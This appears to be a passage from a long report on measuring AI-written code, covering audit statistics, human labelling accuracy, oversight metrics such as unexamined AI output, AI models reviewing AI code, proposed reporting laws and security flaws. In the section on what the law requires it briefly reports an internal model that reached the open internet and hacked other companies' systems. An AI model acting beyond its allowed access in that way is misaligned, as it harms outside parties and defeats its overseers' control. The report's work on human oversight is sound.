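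The method works however biased the detector is, because the audit measures the bias. But a poor detector adds noise. *PPI++* (2023) points out that with inaccurate predictions, the original method can give a wider interval than the labelled sample alone. The remedy is to multiply every prediction by a weight λ, using a formula that *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) restates:

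AI share = λ × F + (A − λ × G) / n.

Here A is the number of audited items that AI wrote and G is the number that the detector flagged. A weight of 1 gives the original method, and a weight of 0 ignores the detector. The table shows the 95% margins for three invented detectors, each with an audit of 400 items and a true share of 69%.

| Detector's errors in the 400 audited items | Margin with λ = 1 | Margin with the best λ |
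|---|---|---|
| 14 missed, 6 wrongly flagged | ±2.2 points | ±2.1 points |
| 52 missed, 16 wrongly flagged | ±3.9 points | ±3.5 points |
| 100 missed, 60 wrongly flagged | ±6.1 points | ±4.5 points |

The audit alone would give a margin of error of ±4.5 points. The first detector cuts that margin by more than half. The third doesn't reduce it, and increases it at full weight. The method treats the auditors' labels as the truth, so it doesn't correct their mistakes.

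### Estimating what two lists both miss

Some organizations have two incomplete lists of AI-generated items but no audit. Capture–recapture, a method that ecologists use to count wild animals, estimates how many items are on neither list.

Suppose 400 items appear on a list of declared marks, 500 on a list from tool logs, and 250 on both. The logs cover 250 of the 400 marked items, or 62.5%. If they cover the same fraction of all AI-generated items, the total is 500 / 0.625, or 800. In general,

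total = (items on list 1 × items on list 2) / items on both.

Together, the two lists contain 650 different items, so the estimate implies that both missed 150. *Acute hepatitis C infection among adults with HIV in the Netherlands* uses an adjusted version, which adds 1 to each of the three counts and subtracts 1 from the result. This version gives 799 here, with a sampling margin of about ±43.

The hepatitis study also lists the conditions for a sound estimate. The population must be clearly defined, and researchers must be able to match cases reliably between the lists. The lists must be independent, and every case must have the same chance of appearing on a given list. Lists of AI use at work are likely to violate the last two conditions, because people who are open about using AI tend to appear on both lists.

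For example, suppose the true total is 1,000 items, half by open developers and half by discreet ones. Each list includes 80% of the open developers' items and 20% of the discreet developers', so each has 500 items. Independent lists of that size would share 250 items, but these share 340 (320 from open developers and 20 from discreet ones). The formula divides by the overlap, so the larger overlap lowers the estimate to 735, more than a quarter below the true total. Someone who uses a private account and deletes every trailer appears on neither list, so the overlap can't reveal that person's work.

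Epidemiologists have the same problem with lists that aren't independent. *The use of capture-recapture methods to provide better estimates of the burden*, a study of norovirus outbreaks from seafood in England, expected its lists to overlap more than independent lists would, because the same environmental health officers might notify several bodies. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends using at least three sources, because the dependence between sources can't be estimated from only two.

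In the October 2025 snapshot, for example, Khosravani and Mockus counted 28,154 Claude Code commits from the bot account and about 844,000 with identifying text in the message. The two groups had 21,971 commits in common. The formula gives a total of about 1.08 million, or 230,000 more than the searches found. But Claude Code writes both marks, so work by users who turn them off would be missing from both lists, which would make the estimate too low. False matches in the message search would make it too high, so the net error could go either way.

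### Labelling by eye

The evidence suggests that labellers can't recognize AI-generated code by reading it, which makes an audit much more expensive. *Distinguishing LLM-generated from Human-written Code by Contrastive Learning* (2024) tested 21 Python developers and 23 Java developers on 20 functions each, half of them written by ChatGPT, with the comments removed. Their average accuracy was 50% for Python and 49.75% for Java. They attributed about 41% of the ChatGPT functions and about 42% of the human ones to ChatGPT, so their labels contained essentially no information about origin.

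That code came from GPT-3.5 in April 2023, and nobody appears to have published a newer test of whether people can recognize AI-generated code. Horikawa and colleagues tested software detectors, and their results suggest that the code itself still contains little evidence of whether AI wrote it. Using only the code changes, one of their detectors distinguished Claude Code's commits from human commits of similar size with an AUC of 0.533, close to guessing.

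People can recognize AI-generated prose much better if they often use language models for writing. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) asked readers to judge whether non-fiction articles were AI-generated. Four people who didn't use language models for writing marked 56.7% of the AI articles as AI-generated, but also about 52% of the human ones. Five people who often used them for writing marked 92.7% of the AI articles as AI-generated, and about 4% of the human ones. The majority vote of those five was wrong on only one of 300 articles.

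Individual experts were less dependable. One caught at least 86.7% of the articles by GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only 16.7% of those by o1-pro, a model that came out during the study. An audit that relied on one or two such readers could badly undercount AI-generated text when staff switched models.

Knowing the subject doesn't seem to be enough to recognize AI-generated text. In *Confidence without consensus?*, urologists correctly classified 49.3% of abstracts in their own field, and the paper cites results from 44.7% to 68% for similar tests. Judging the degree of AI involvement is harder still. In *Ability of AI detection tools and humans to accurately identify different forms*, raters sorted texts into five categories, ranging from purely human through lightly and heavily AI-edited to fully AI-generated. They placed 19% of the texts correctly, while random guessing would give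 20%.

The strongest language models may now label prose better than most people do. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) reports near-zero false positive rates, though the rates rise on newer text. One of its categories counts human text as AI prose once a language model has edited it, however lightly. The lightest edit changed a median of 2% of the words. A correct answer in that category is therefore evidence that AI assisted with the text, but not that AI wrote it.

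### Missing logs and faulty memories

Logs may cover only a small part of a project. *Between the Commits* (2026) examined 205 repositories from the SWE-chat dataset and found a median of 8 logged sessions per repository, and 17.6% of the repositories had only one.

The AI share in this dataset depends heavily on whether unlogged work counts. Baumann and colleagues attribute an average of 55.3% of committed lines to agents, based on logged sessions. *Between the Commits* reports a median share of AI-authored commits of 0% over each repository's whole history. Those histories can include years before the developers used an agent and later agent work that nobody logged. An auditor who labels every item without a log as human would misclassify that unlogged agent work.

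Companies can prevent some of these gaps by deciding in advance what to keep. *Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability* (2026) found that AI-written summaries of session logs shortened or obscured what the agent had decided. It suggests keeping full logs of recent work and compressing older ones. For a quarterly audit, a company would have to keep the full logs until the auditors had finished with that quarter.

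Interviews can fill some gaps, but developers don't always remember which lines are theirs. Developers interviewed for *Choose Your Own Adventure* (2026) had trouble separating AI-generated code from their own, and one complained that new AI code appeared among their uncommitted edits. Auditors should therefore hold interviews soon after the merge and ask for the developer's account before showing the log, so that the log doesn't influence the account.

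### Staff reactions, cost and privacy

Staff who know about an audit may change their habits or conceal their AI use. DX's *AI-authored code has nearly doubled, but so has PR size* warns that they may also overstate it to signal good performance. Sampling work that is already merged limits the problem because staff can no longer change how they wrote it, but they can still delete logs or mislead an interviewer. Withholding individual results from managers would remove part of the motive.

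Auditing a sample takes considerable staff time. If two labellers each spend 20 minutes on an item and an auditor then interviews its author for 10 minutes, each item takes an hour of staff time, including the author's. Checking 400 items would take 400 hours, or ten weeks of full-time work for one person. Only reading the items is cheaper. Russell and colleagues paid $2 per judgement, so five readers could each judge 400 short articles for a total of $4,000, but they would have only the finished text to go on.

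Session logs can also contain passwords, customer data and private remarks about colleagues. A careful audit would retrieve only the sessions that touched the sampled files, use auditors from outside the author's chain of command, and keep the label but not the transcript. It should also avoid publishing percentages for very small teams, where the figure could identify one person.

### Published audits

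No organization appears to have published an audit that combines a random sample of all its output with session logs and interviews. Several projects have done part of this. Khosravani and Mockus hand-labelled random samples, but only of items with an AI trace, so they can't tell what share of unmarked commits AI wrote. Baumann and colleagues used session logs to trace code line by line, but only for developers who chose to publish their logs. They describe these developers as early adopters who may not represent other users.

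The software company Unleash has come close to labelling a complete list. Unleash's *What does AI-assisted development look like in a big open source project?* reports that the company began labelling all its pull requests by degree of AI use at the end of September 2025, with categories that include "all-ai" and "mostly-ai". Unleash applies the labels itself, and no outsider has audited them. Its main repository gets only 30 to 50 commits a week, so an auditor could check a useful sample of the labels against session logs in a few weeks.

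## Using the figures for oversight

An audit can establish, to within a few percentage points, how much of a company's code AI wrote. To judge whether people still control that code, a manager, customer or regulator also needs to know whether a person examined it, who is responsible if it fails, which model wrote it, and what instructions the model was given.

### AI-generated and unexamined output

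AI-generated output is unexamined if no person read it closely enough to have a fair chance of noticing a serious fault. If p is the AI share and e is the fraction of AI output that people examined, then

unexamined AI share = p × (1 − e).

Suppose three firms each merge 100,000 lines in a month.

| | Firm A | Firm B | Firm C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines that AI wrote | 80,000 | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| AI lines that a person examined | 76,000 | 20,000 | 4,000 |
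| AI share | 80% | 80% | 40% |
| Unexamined AI share | 4% | 60% | 36% |

Firms A and B could publish the same AI share, although B has 15 times as much unexamined AI code. Firm C has half of A's AI share but nine times as much unexamined AI code. Changes in the AI share over time can be misleading in the same way. If A's AI share rose from 80% to 95% and people still examined 95% of the AI code, unexamined AI code would rise from 4% to 4.75% of all merged lines. If the AI share stayed at 80% but people examined only 75% of the AI code, unexamined AI code would rise to 20% of all merged lines.

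The other two questions matter most after something goes wrong. A company may need a list of every change that a faulty model made. The company can't get this list from a percentage, but providing one was one purpose of the Linux kernel's detailed AI tag. The company will also want to find a person who can explain each change, and the person recorded in Git may only have pressed the merge button.

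### When AI writes and reviews the code

Anthropic says that human review has become "a new bottleneck", and the eightfold rise in merged code per engineer since 2024 shows why. If engineers had read every line in 2024 and still spent the same amount of time reviewing code at the same speed, they would now read one line in eight. Anthropic doesn't publish the share of its merged code that people read, so the real share could be much higher or lower.

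An automated Claude reviewer now checks proposed changes for bugs, security flaws and other defects before they can merge. In a retrospective analysis, Anthropic found that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai service. The checks in use at the time had missed those bugs, so catching a third is a useful gain, but the rest would still have reached users. Anthropic gives no false alarm rate.

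Anthropic credits its AI reviewer with catching mistakes that its engineers missed. This is weaker evidence that the reviewer will catch mistakes in code Claude wrote, because a model may overlook the same faults when reviewing as when writing. Suppose a human reviewer and an AI reviewer each miss 40 of every 100 faults. If their misses are unrelated, 16 faults get past both. If a second AI reviewer replaces the person and misses the same faults as the first, 40 get past both, even though the AI share of the code is unchanged.

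Once AI does some of the reviewing, a company could truthfully report that 100% of its changes were "reviewed" even if no person had read any of them. An overseer therefore needs separate figures for output reviewed by a person, output reviewed only by AI, and output not reviewed at all. AI can also help produce the figures. Anthropic, for example, uses a Claude model to judge whether Claude's coding sessions succeeded.

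The AI share also becomes less informative as it approaches 100%. Anthropic expects that once AI writes code as well as people do, people will stop writing code and only review it. From then on, the AI share would stay about the same whether people read all of the code or none of it.

### Metrics for automated AI research

Unexamined output is a particular concern at AI laboratories, where AI increasingly helps build the next AI systems. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics for tracking this, which do not include the AI share of code. The metrics are meant to show how far automation has gone, whether it speeds up AI progress, and whether it widens the "oversight gap", the difference between the oversight that research needs and the oversight it gets.

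Defect rates are the metric closest to the problem of unexamined output. A company would randomly sample pull requests, experiment analyses and training run logs. For each item, it would record whether a person reviewed it, how much AI helped with the review, what defects emerged, how severe they were and when someone found them. It would then compare defect rates at different levels of review.

Comparing defects in reviewed and unreviewed changes can be misleading because a company may send its riskiest changes to human reviewers. Those changes may have more defects than the unreviewed ones, even if the reviewers do excellent work. Chan and colleagues also point out that existing checks may catch human errors better than AI errors. The company must first know which outputs are AI-generated, so this metric depends on the methods in the earlier sections.

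A metric that is easier to produce is a list of what AI systems may do, such as changing production code or starting a training run, and what human approval each action needs. It is easier because companies that use agents have to make these decisions anyway. However, the list records only the policy, and in practice staff may grant exceptions easily or approve requests without looking at them.

Companies would collect most of the data themselves. Chan and colleagues recommend that governments set up confidential reporting, perhaps publishing only totals for the whole industry. They name four promising candidates:

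- the use of AI in high-stakes decisions
- incidents in which AI systems tried to subvert research
- how companies divide their computing power among activities
- computing costs as a share of research spending

Outside researchers could estimate staff numbers and computing power use from public sources. The defect metric is not among the four candidates for government reporting, although it bears most directly on whether human review works. It takes more effort than the other oversight metrics, and its results could embarrass a company.

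Two other proposals would measure human review directly. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, based on a workshop held by a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests tracking how often people review different tasks or intervene in them. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a plan by a US advocacy group, would require developers to report to the federal government each quarter what share of autonomous outputs a person examined. They would also have to report major changes in automation within four business days. The plan covers only companies that have begun training a model with at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and that spent at least $100 million on training in the past year.

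The U.S. House of Representatives' *Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act* (August 2026) is a narrower bill. It would apply only to developers that sign an agreement with the government to test a model before release. On request, they would have to disclose how much AI had helped to develop the model. This could include an estimate of AI use "without human review" and a description of how the developer made the estimate.

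### Thresholds in safety frameworks

AI laboratories publish safety frameworks that name the capabilities that will lead them to add safeguards, and several of these frameworks include automated AI research. Chan and colleagues report that version 3 of Anthropic's framework set its threshold at compressing two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold if, compared with 2024, it helps the company's researchers as much as giving each of them a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant would. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches "High" until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. At the "Critical" threshold, it also requires safeguards during development. These rules may change, because eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that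 OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting its safety rules.

Both thresholds concern how much AI helps research, so a high share of AI-written code doesn't show that a model has crossed either one. AI could write 95% of a laboratory's code while its researchers spend most of their time waiting for experiments to run. Better evidence would come from tests on research tasks, surveys of researchers, or the yearly fall in the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance. Figures on human review are instead useful for checking whether safeguards still work once a model has crossed a threshold.

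The thresholds can be as ambiguous as the AI share. Anthropic had to clarify one in version 3.1 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, because readers could take it to mean doubling either the rate of progress in AI capabilities or researchers' productivity. Productivity could double without progress doubling if computing power were the limit. The version effective from July (Anthropic, 2026) provides for risk reports and external review, so Anthropic could publish figures on human review in those reports and have outsiders check them.

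### What the law requires in late 2026

No law in force in December 2026 appears to require a company to report its AI share or the fraction of AI output that people examine. The main legal duties concern marking content and managing severe risks.

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable format. According to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026), systems that came onto the market on or after 2 August 2026 had to comply from that date, and older ones had until 2 December. Both dates have now passed. An amending regulation set the later date, which Ropes & Gray's *You Talkin' to Me* describes as the only extension for Article 50. Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* notes that the European Commission has published guidelines and that there is also a voluntary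 code of practice on marking.

The duty to mark AI-generated output falls on the provider of the AI system, and a company that uses the system doesn't have to count the marks. A count would miss any text that lost its mark when staff pasted or rewrote it.

Article 50(4) separately requires those who publish AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest to disclose that AI generated it. Usercentrics' *EU AI Act* explains that an exemption applies if a person reviews the content before publication and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. The exemption therefore depends on review and responsibility, regardless of how much of the text is AI-generated. A newspaper could lawfully publish a thousand AI-written articles without labels if its editors had reviewed them all, and a count of labels would miss those articles.

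California's frontier AI law, SB 53, covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. According to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), they must publish a framework that covers, among other things, catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of that risk, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The summaries are exempt from public records requests. According to a California State Assembly analysis, amendments removed these internal assessments from the bill's public disclosure requirements.

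A developer could comply with SB 53 without measuring what share of its research is done by AI. The think tank IFP concludes that neither SB 53 nor New York's similar RAISE Act requires disclosures specific to automated research. It adds that neither law would have required OpenAI to disclose a recent incident in which an internal model reached the open internet and hacked other companies' systems.

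### Should the figures be mandatory?

The main argument for mandatory figures is that voluntary ones are patchy. CSET says this is because companies have little incentive to collect the data, much of it is commercially sensitive, and companies may release only what supports a story that attracts investors. ARI argues that human oversight shrinks as automation grows, so governments should set up reporting before the need becomes urgent.

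Mandatory figures would also need outside checks, because the reported figures could be too high or too low. A company seeking investment may overstate its automation, as prosecutors say Nate's founder did. Chan and colleagues warn that an AI laboratory might understate it for fear of government intervention.

IFP wants companies to publish many of these metrics, including how often people review each type of task, but it opposes a legal mandate for them. It would limit mandatory public disclosure to risk management and related matters. Some participants in CSET's workshop with government experience said that AI companies were willing to share information informally. A strict duty to disclose could give company lawyers more control over what is shared and could write outdated measures into law. These are serious objections to detailed legislation, but informal sharing leaves the government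 dependent on companies' goodwill.

Companies could also game the figures. Suppose a rule requires people to examine 90% of pull requests. A company with 1,000 pull requests could meet the target by examining 900 small ones and skipping 100 huge ones that contain half of its code. Weighting by lines would prevent that, but reviewers could still approve changes after a glance. Time records offer a rough check. If careful reading takes an hour per 400 lines, 60,000 lines require 150 hours, and a company whose reviewers spent 15 hours did not examine them properly. ARI's proposal includes a similar test of whether the volume and speed of AI output still let a supervisor assess each action.

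Trade secrets are a stronger objection to public figures than to confidential ones. A breakdown of computing power could show competitors which research a laboratory is prioritizing. ARI would keep the filings confidential and require public summaries only on safety, evaluation and oversight. SB 53 lets developers redact trade secrets from published documents, but requires them to describe and justify the redactions and keep the full text for five years. IFP considers the commercial concerns manageable because the public interest in automated research is so great.

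Measurement can also turn into surveillance of staff. One of Chan and colleagues' metrics uses software to sort researchers' time into categories, possibly with an AI system that classifies what is on their screens. A regulator would need only the averages, but the employer would hold a detailed record of each person's day. Checking a random sample of finished work collects much less personal data and gives better evidence of whether people examined the output.

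A mandatory figure could also mislead if the rule didn't define it. The invented company in the first section could report its "AI share" as either 40% or 77.5%. A usable rule would have to specify the unit, the denominator, the degree of AI involvement and whether review by AI counts. ARI would put broad categories in the law and leave the measurement rules to a regulator, which could update them as tools change. Whenever a definition changed, companies could report figures under both the old and new definitions for a few quarters, so that readers didn't mistake the new definition for a change in practice. The House bill would accept whatever metric a developer already keeps, which is easier, but the results would not be comparable between companies.

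These objections justify caution about a single public percentage. They are weaker against confidential filings by a few large laboratories, if the filings use a fixed definition of AI-generated output and outsiders check random samples.

### Matching methods to questions

| Question | Most suitable evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| How much did AI produce? | Tool logs matched to merged work, corrected with an audit sample | Auditors can't always trace unlogged AI use |
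| How much did a person examine? | Review records and interviews for a random sample | An approval may follow only a glance |
| Who answers for it? | A named person who accepts responsibility for each change | The person may not understand the change |
| Which model and instructions made it? | Session logs linked to each commit | Staff may delete logs or use private accounts |

Declared marks give outsiders a rough minimum for the first question, and they help with the fourth if they name the model. Detectors can help an outsider estimate the AI share of a large body of prose, but they can't show whether anyone checked the text. Surveys are weak evidence of AI share, though an anonymous one might reveal that reviewers routinely approve code they haven't read.

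Review records can also understate how much people examined. An engineer who directs an agent may read every line before opening a pull request, but Git doesn't record this. If a colleague then approves the change in ten seconds, the record looks like careless review, even though the engineer checked the code closely. An auditor would have to ask the engineer what they read, and could test the answer by asking them to explain part of the change.

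## Counting security flaws in AI-generated code

A security flaw is a mistake in code that an attacker could exploit, for example to read other people's data. People who ask whether AI is making software less safe usually want to know either how the flaw rate of AI-generated code compares with that of human code, or how many flaws AI introduced. The comparison helps a company decide how closely to review AI's work. Both figures require knowing which code AI wrote, so any method that misses AI code also gets these figures wrong.

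### How missed AI code distorts the results

Suppose a company has 100,000 lines of code, half of them written by AI. The AI lines have 2 flaws per thousand and the human lines have 1. The company identifies AI code by declared marks, which appear on 40% of the AI lines and none of the human lines.

| Code | Lines | Flaws | Flaws per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-authored, marked | 20,000 | 40 | 2 |
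| AI-authored, unmarked | 30,000 | 60 | 2 |
| Human | 50,000 | 50 | 1 |
| All unmarked code | 80,000 | 110 | 1.375 |

An analyst who treats unmarked code as human would compare 2 with 1.375 and find a ratio of about 1.45 instead of the true ratio of 2. The analyst would also attribute 40 of the 150 flaws (27%) to AI, when AI introduced 100 (67%).

If R is the true ratio and w is the fraction of unmarked code that AI wrote, then

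measured ratio = R / (1 + w × (R − 1)).

Here w is 30,000 / 80,000, or 0.375. It grows as AI writes more of the code, even if the marks stay equally reliable. If AI wrote 90% of the lines, w would be 0.84 and the measured ratio 1.08. A company that tracked this ratio for several years could conclude that AI code had become almost as safe as human code, although neither flaw rate had changed. The same error would understate an advantage if AI code had half as many flaws as human code. At an AI share of 50%, the measured ratio would then be 0.62 instead of 0.5.

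An audit can correct the ratio by estimating w, the AI-generated share of unmarked code, from a random sample of that code. If w is 0.375 and h is the flaw rate of human code, then 1.375 = 0.375 × 2 + 0.625 × h, which gives h = 1. This works only if marked and unmarked AI code have the same flaw rate. Tracing the origin of all 110 flaws in unmarked code would avoid that assumption and is manageable.

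Because flaws are rare, chance also affects the comparison. Even if the company knew who wrote every line, 100 AI flaws against 50 human ones would give a 95% interval for the ratio of roughly 1.4 to 2.8. A company with a fifth as much code would have about 20 and 10 flaws, and its interval would run from 0.9 to 4.3, so it could not tell from its own flaws whether AI code was worse.

### Flaws in marked commits

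In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) examined 302,579 commits with AI marks from 6,299 GitHub repositories. They used static analysis, in which a program searches code for suspicious patterns without running it. They checked each changed file before and after the commit, and counted an issue as introduced if it appeared only afterward and on a line the commit had changed.

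Liu and colleagues found 22,687 security issues in 5,142 commits, or 1.7% of the commits they studied. Most of the other issues, such as unused variables, made code harder to maintain. AI-marked commits introduced about 1.5 times as many security issues as they fixed. This doesn't show that AI is worse than people, because a growing project gains code, and therefore flaws, whoever writes it. The researchers left out a human comparison group because unmarked commits may also contain AI code.

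Many of these issues are risky patterns that no attacker could exploit yet. In one project, Copilot wrote a system command that would become dangerous only if an outsider's input later reached it. A person then removed the pattern. In a Microsoft project, Copilot wrote code that inserted a user-supplied name directly into a database query, which could have let an attacker steal data. That code stayed in the repository for several weeks.

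Two of the researchers checked 99 reported issues of all kinds by hand and judged 85.9% to be real. They also report 100% recall, but a sample of reported issues can't show how many real issues were missed.

The main result is that 22.7% of the issues were still present in the latest version of the code, but the true figure may be higher. The published accuracy figures imply that the system labelled 45 of the 99 issues in the sample as still present and was right about 39. They also imply that it labelled the other 54 as gone when 9 of them were still there. If the same error rates hold for the full set, about 33% of the issues survived. This correction is only rough because the sample is small and had twice the overall survival rate. The 22.7% also covers every kind of issue, and security flaws may survive at a different rate from issues such as unused variables.

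Khosravani and Mockus compared commits marked as AI with other commits in the same projects. The last column of the table, explained below, compares how often AI commits came just before human bug fixes with how often this would happen by chance.

| Agent | AI commits later reverted | Human commits later reverted | AI commits that fix bugs | Human commits that fix bugs | AI commits before human bug fixes, relative to chance |
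|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 1.1% | 1.6% | 55.4% | 41.8% | 0.33 |
| OpenHands | 1.38% | 1.03% | 48.2% | 35.9% | 0.38 |
| Aider | 0.17% | 0.90% | 37.6% | 30.0% | 0.56 |

Developers reverted (undid) commits by Claude Code and Aider less often than human commits, and commits by OpenHands more often. A low revert rate may mean that the code was good, or that nobody looked at it closely enough to object. The bug-fix columns show that people use these agents heavily for repairs, not that the agents cause more bugs.

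For the last column, Khosravani and Mockus took each human bug fix and found the previous commit to the same file. An agent that made 10% of a project's commits should have made about 10% of these earlier commits by chance. Claude Code made only a third as many as expected. Taken at face value, this means AI commits lead to fewer bugs than human ones.

Khosravani and Mockus call this the weakest of their evidence on quality. Between 15% and 46% of the later commits are missing from the archive, so the previous commit on record is often not the actual previous commit. The measure also leaves out bugs that an agent introduced and an agent later fixed. They checked it against line-by-line tracing on 357 cases, and the two methods gave the same result 99% of the time. But line-by-line tracing attributed only about 1% of those bugs to AI, so a method that attributed every bug to a person would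 have matched it almost as often.

These comparisons cover bugs in general, not security flaws. The "human" commits also include any in which developers used AI without declaring it. Both studies miss mistakes that someone corrected before committing the code, as *Between the Commits* points out. That matters little for the safety of the finished product, but it means commit data can't show how often a tool makes mistakes.

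### Why better recall is not enough

The correction above assumed that declared AI code is typical of all AI code, but it may not be. Suppose that people who declare their AI use also review the code carefully, so that the company's 20,000 marked AI lines have only 1 flaw per thousand. If the 30,000 unmarked AI lines have 2.67 per thousand, AI code as a whole still has 2 per thousand, twice the rate of human code. But the unmarked code, which includes both AI and human lines, has 130 flaws in 80,000 lines, so the measured ratio is 0.62 and AI code appears safer than human code.

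The error could also go the other way, because some developers don't label AI code that they have heavily reworked. If reworking removes flaws, labeled code will have more flaws on average than AI code in general.

Finding every AI line would remove this problem, but the comparison could still be unfair because people may give AI different work than they do themselves. Suppose code that handles web requests has 3 flaws per thousand lines and internal scripts have 0.5, whoever writes them. If 80% of AI lines and 20% of human lines handle web requests, and the rest are internal scripts, AI code will have 2.5 flaws per thousand lines and human code will have 1. AI code will have 2.5 times the flaw rate overall, even though AI and people have the same rate on each type of code.

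The mix of tasks also depends on whether researchers collect pull requests or direct commits. Khosravani and Mockus found that bug fixes made up 27% of Devin's pull requests but 46% of its direct commits.

One remedy is to compare each piece of AI code with similar human code. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories*, identified AI code through comments such as "generated by ChatGPT". They matched it with code of similar length, in the same programming language, from a nearby folder in the same repository. The matched code had to predate the project's first known AI commit, which reduces the risk that it contained undeclared AI work.

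On more than 50 measures, AI and human code differed much less than laboratory studies had suggested. The security results varied by programming language. This design is fairer than comparing all marked code with all unmarked code, but functions in the same folder can still do very different jobs, and developers who credit ChatGPT in a comment may not be typical of those who use coding agents. Hand checks suggest that about 13% of the functions labelled as AI-generated were not clearly AI-generated.

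### Tracing published vulnerabilities to AI tools

Researchers can also start from known flaws and work backward. Security researchers publish many of the vulnerabilities they find in public databases, often with a CVE number, an identifier from a shared international catalogue. At the Georgia Institute of Technology, the Vibe Security Radar traces these vulnerabilities to AI tools in five steps:

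1. It collects published vulnerabilities from several databases.
2. It looks for the commit that fixed each one.
3. It uses Git's "blame" command to find the commit that introduced the faulty lines.
4. It checks that commit for AI marks, such as a co-author trailer or a bot's email address.
5. If it finds one, a language model judges whether the commit really caused the vulnerability.

By 24 March 2026, Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* had listed 78 AI-linked vulnerabilities, 43 of them of high or critical severity. The 78 made up 0.17% of the 46,831 security advisories it had scanned since May 2025. But the researchers could trace only the 24% of advisories that had a known fix, about 11,200, and the 78 make up 0.7% of those.

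Neither percentage estimates AI's share of vulnerabilities. In The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*, the project's founder, Hanqing Zhao, said the count, then 74, was a lower bound and not a ratio. The researchers had found no sign of AI for the other advisories. Many of those flaws are probably in code that people wrote before coding agents existed.

Zhao estimated the true number at 400 to 700, five to ten times the number detected, in an interview for Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*. The estimate draws on projects like OpenClaw, which has more than 300 advisories and relies heavily on AI-generated code. Its developers removed most of the AI marks, so the researchers could confirm only about 20 cases. If AI-generated code caused all 300, the researchers confirmed less than 7% of them.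 OpenClaw alone would then account for much of the estimated total, and other projects may remove marks far less often.

Ranking tools by their vulnerability counts is also unreliable, because some tools mark their code more clearly than others. Claude Code and Copilot account for most cases, but Georgia Tech's *Bad Vibes* quotes Zhao as saying that this is partly because they leave the clearest signatures.

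The monthly count rose from 6 in January 2026 to 15 in February and 35 in March. More AI-generated code is a likely cause, but the count would also rise if more tools signed their work or researchers found flaws faster. Discovery has since sped up. Epoch AI (2026) reports that notable organizations published about 2,500 high- and critical-severity CVEs in July, roughly five times the monthly record before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities. Anyone who extends the Radar's series past March would have to separate the effect of faster discovery from any change in AI-generated code.

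The Radar's notes on its software, also titled *Vibe Security Radar*, describe the figures as "a strict lower bound", but false matches could make them too high, as with other counts of AI marks. The tracing step can pick the wrong commit, particularly one that only reformatted the code. If an agent reformatted a file that a person wrote, an old flaw could be attributed to the agent. The opposite error is possible when a person reformats AI code. Missing security checks are also hard to trace, because when a fix only adds lines, there is no faulty line to look up. The language model that judges causes can correct some of these errors but may introduce others.

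Zhao's team is developing models that recognize AI code by its style, which would help where developers have removed the marks. False positives would be a serious problem, because a detector that wrongly flagged 1% of human code would link about 110 of the 11,200 traceable vulnerabilities to AI, more than the Radar's total count. Checking whether the flagged commit caused the flaw would not remove these errors, since human commits can cause flaws too.

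### Laboratory tests

Laboratory tests avoid the attribution problem because the researchers generate the code themselves. The best known come from Veracode, which sells software for finding and fixing security flaws. In its *2026 GenAI Code Security Report*, published in July 2026, an average of 56% of generated samples passed a security test, compared with 55% in the first report a year earlier.

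Veracode tested 11 new models on 80 programming tasks and checked each answer for a particular kind of flaw. The instructions did not mention security, according to the company's July announcement. Models avoided the flaw in 83% of answers tested for SQL injection, which lets an attacker alter a database query, and 87% of those tested for weak cryptography. They avoided it in only 15% of answers tested for cross-site scripting, which lets an attacker run code in another user's browser, and 12% of those tested for log injection, which lets an attacker forge log entries.

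The July average is out of date, since Veracode (2026) reported 62% in October. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol shared the top score of 73%. Vonk (2026), in *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy*, points out that nearly all the gain came from one kind of flaw. The pass rates for SQL injection and weak cryptography hardly changed, and the rate for cross-site scripting rose only to 18%. Part of the increase may also come from a different choice of models, since the October test covered 18 models.

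A test of this size can't reliably distinguish models with similar scores. If the October test also had 80 tasks, the margin of error on a score of 73% would be about ±10 points. Veracode called 73% a record, up from 68%, but Veracode (2025) had reported 72% for GPT-5 Mini a year earlier.

Veracode chose tasks where a security mistake was possible, while most commits involve no such risk, so its 44% failure rate doesn't measure how much AI-generated code in use has a security flaw. Liu and colleagues found security issues in 1.7% of AI-marked commits, but the two figures use different units and checks. The Veracode test shows what a model tends to do when nobody asks for secure code, which is useful for choosing a model. A company may also give its agents security instructions, scan their code and have people review it before merging, so the test doesn't show which flaws reach production.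 The published results don't include people doing the same tasks, so they can't show whether AI is worse than a human programmer.

Veracode benefits if companies conclude that AI code needs more checking, and its report recommends the kind of verification tools it sells. This doesn't make the pass rates wrong, but it is a reason to look carefully at how the company presents them. The report says that AI writes about half of committed code in organizations that have adopted AI coding tools. *AI-generated code security has stalled at 56%* (Constantin, 2026) summarizes this as half of all code.

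### What to record

An organization that wants to trace a flaw to a tool has to keep the evidence before anyone finds the flaw. For each change, it should record:

- the AI tool and the exact version of the model, because a vendor can replace the model behind a product name
- which lines the AI wrote and which a person later changed
- the prompts and the project's standing instructions to the agent at the time
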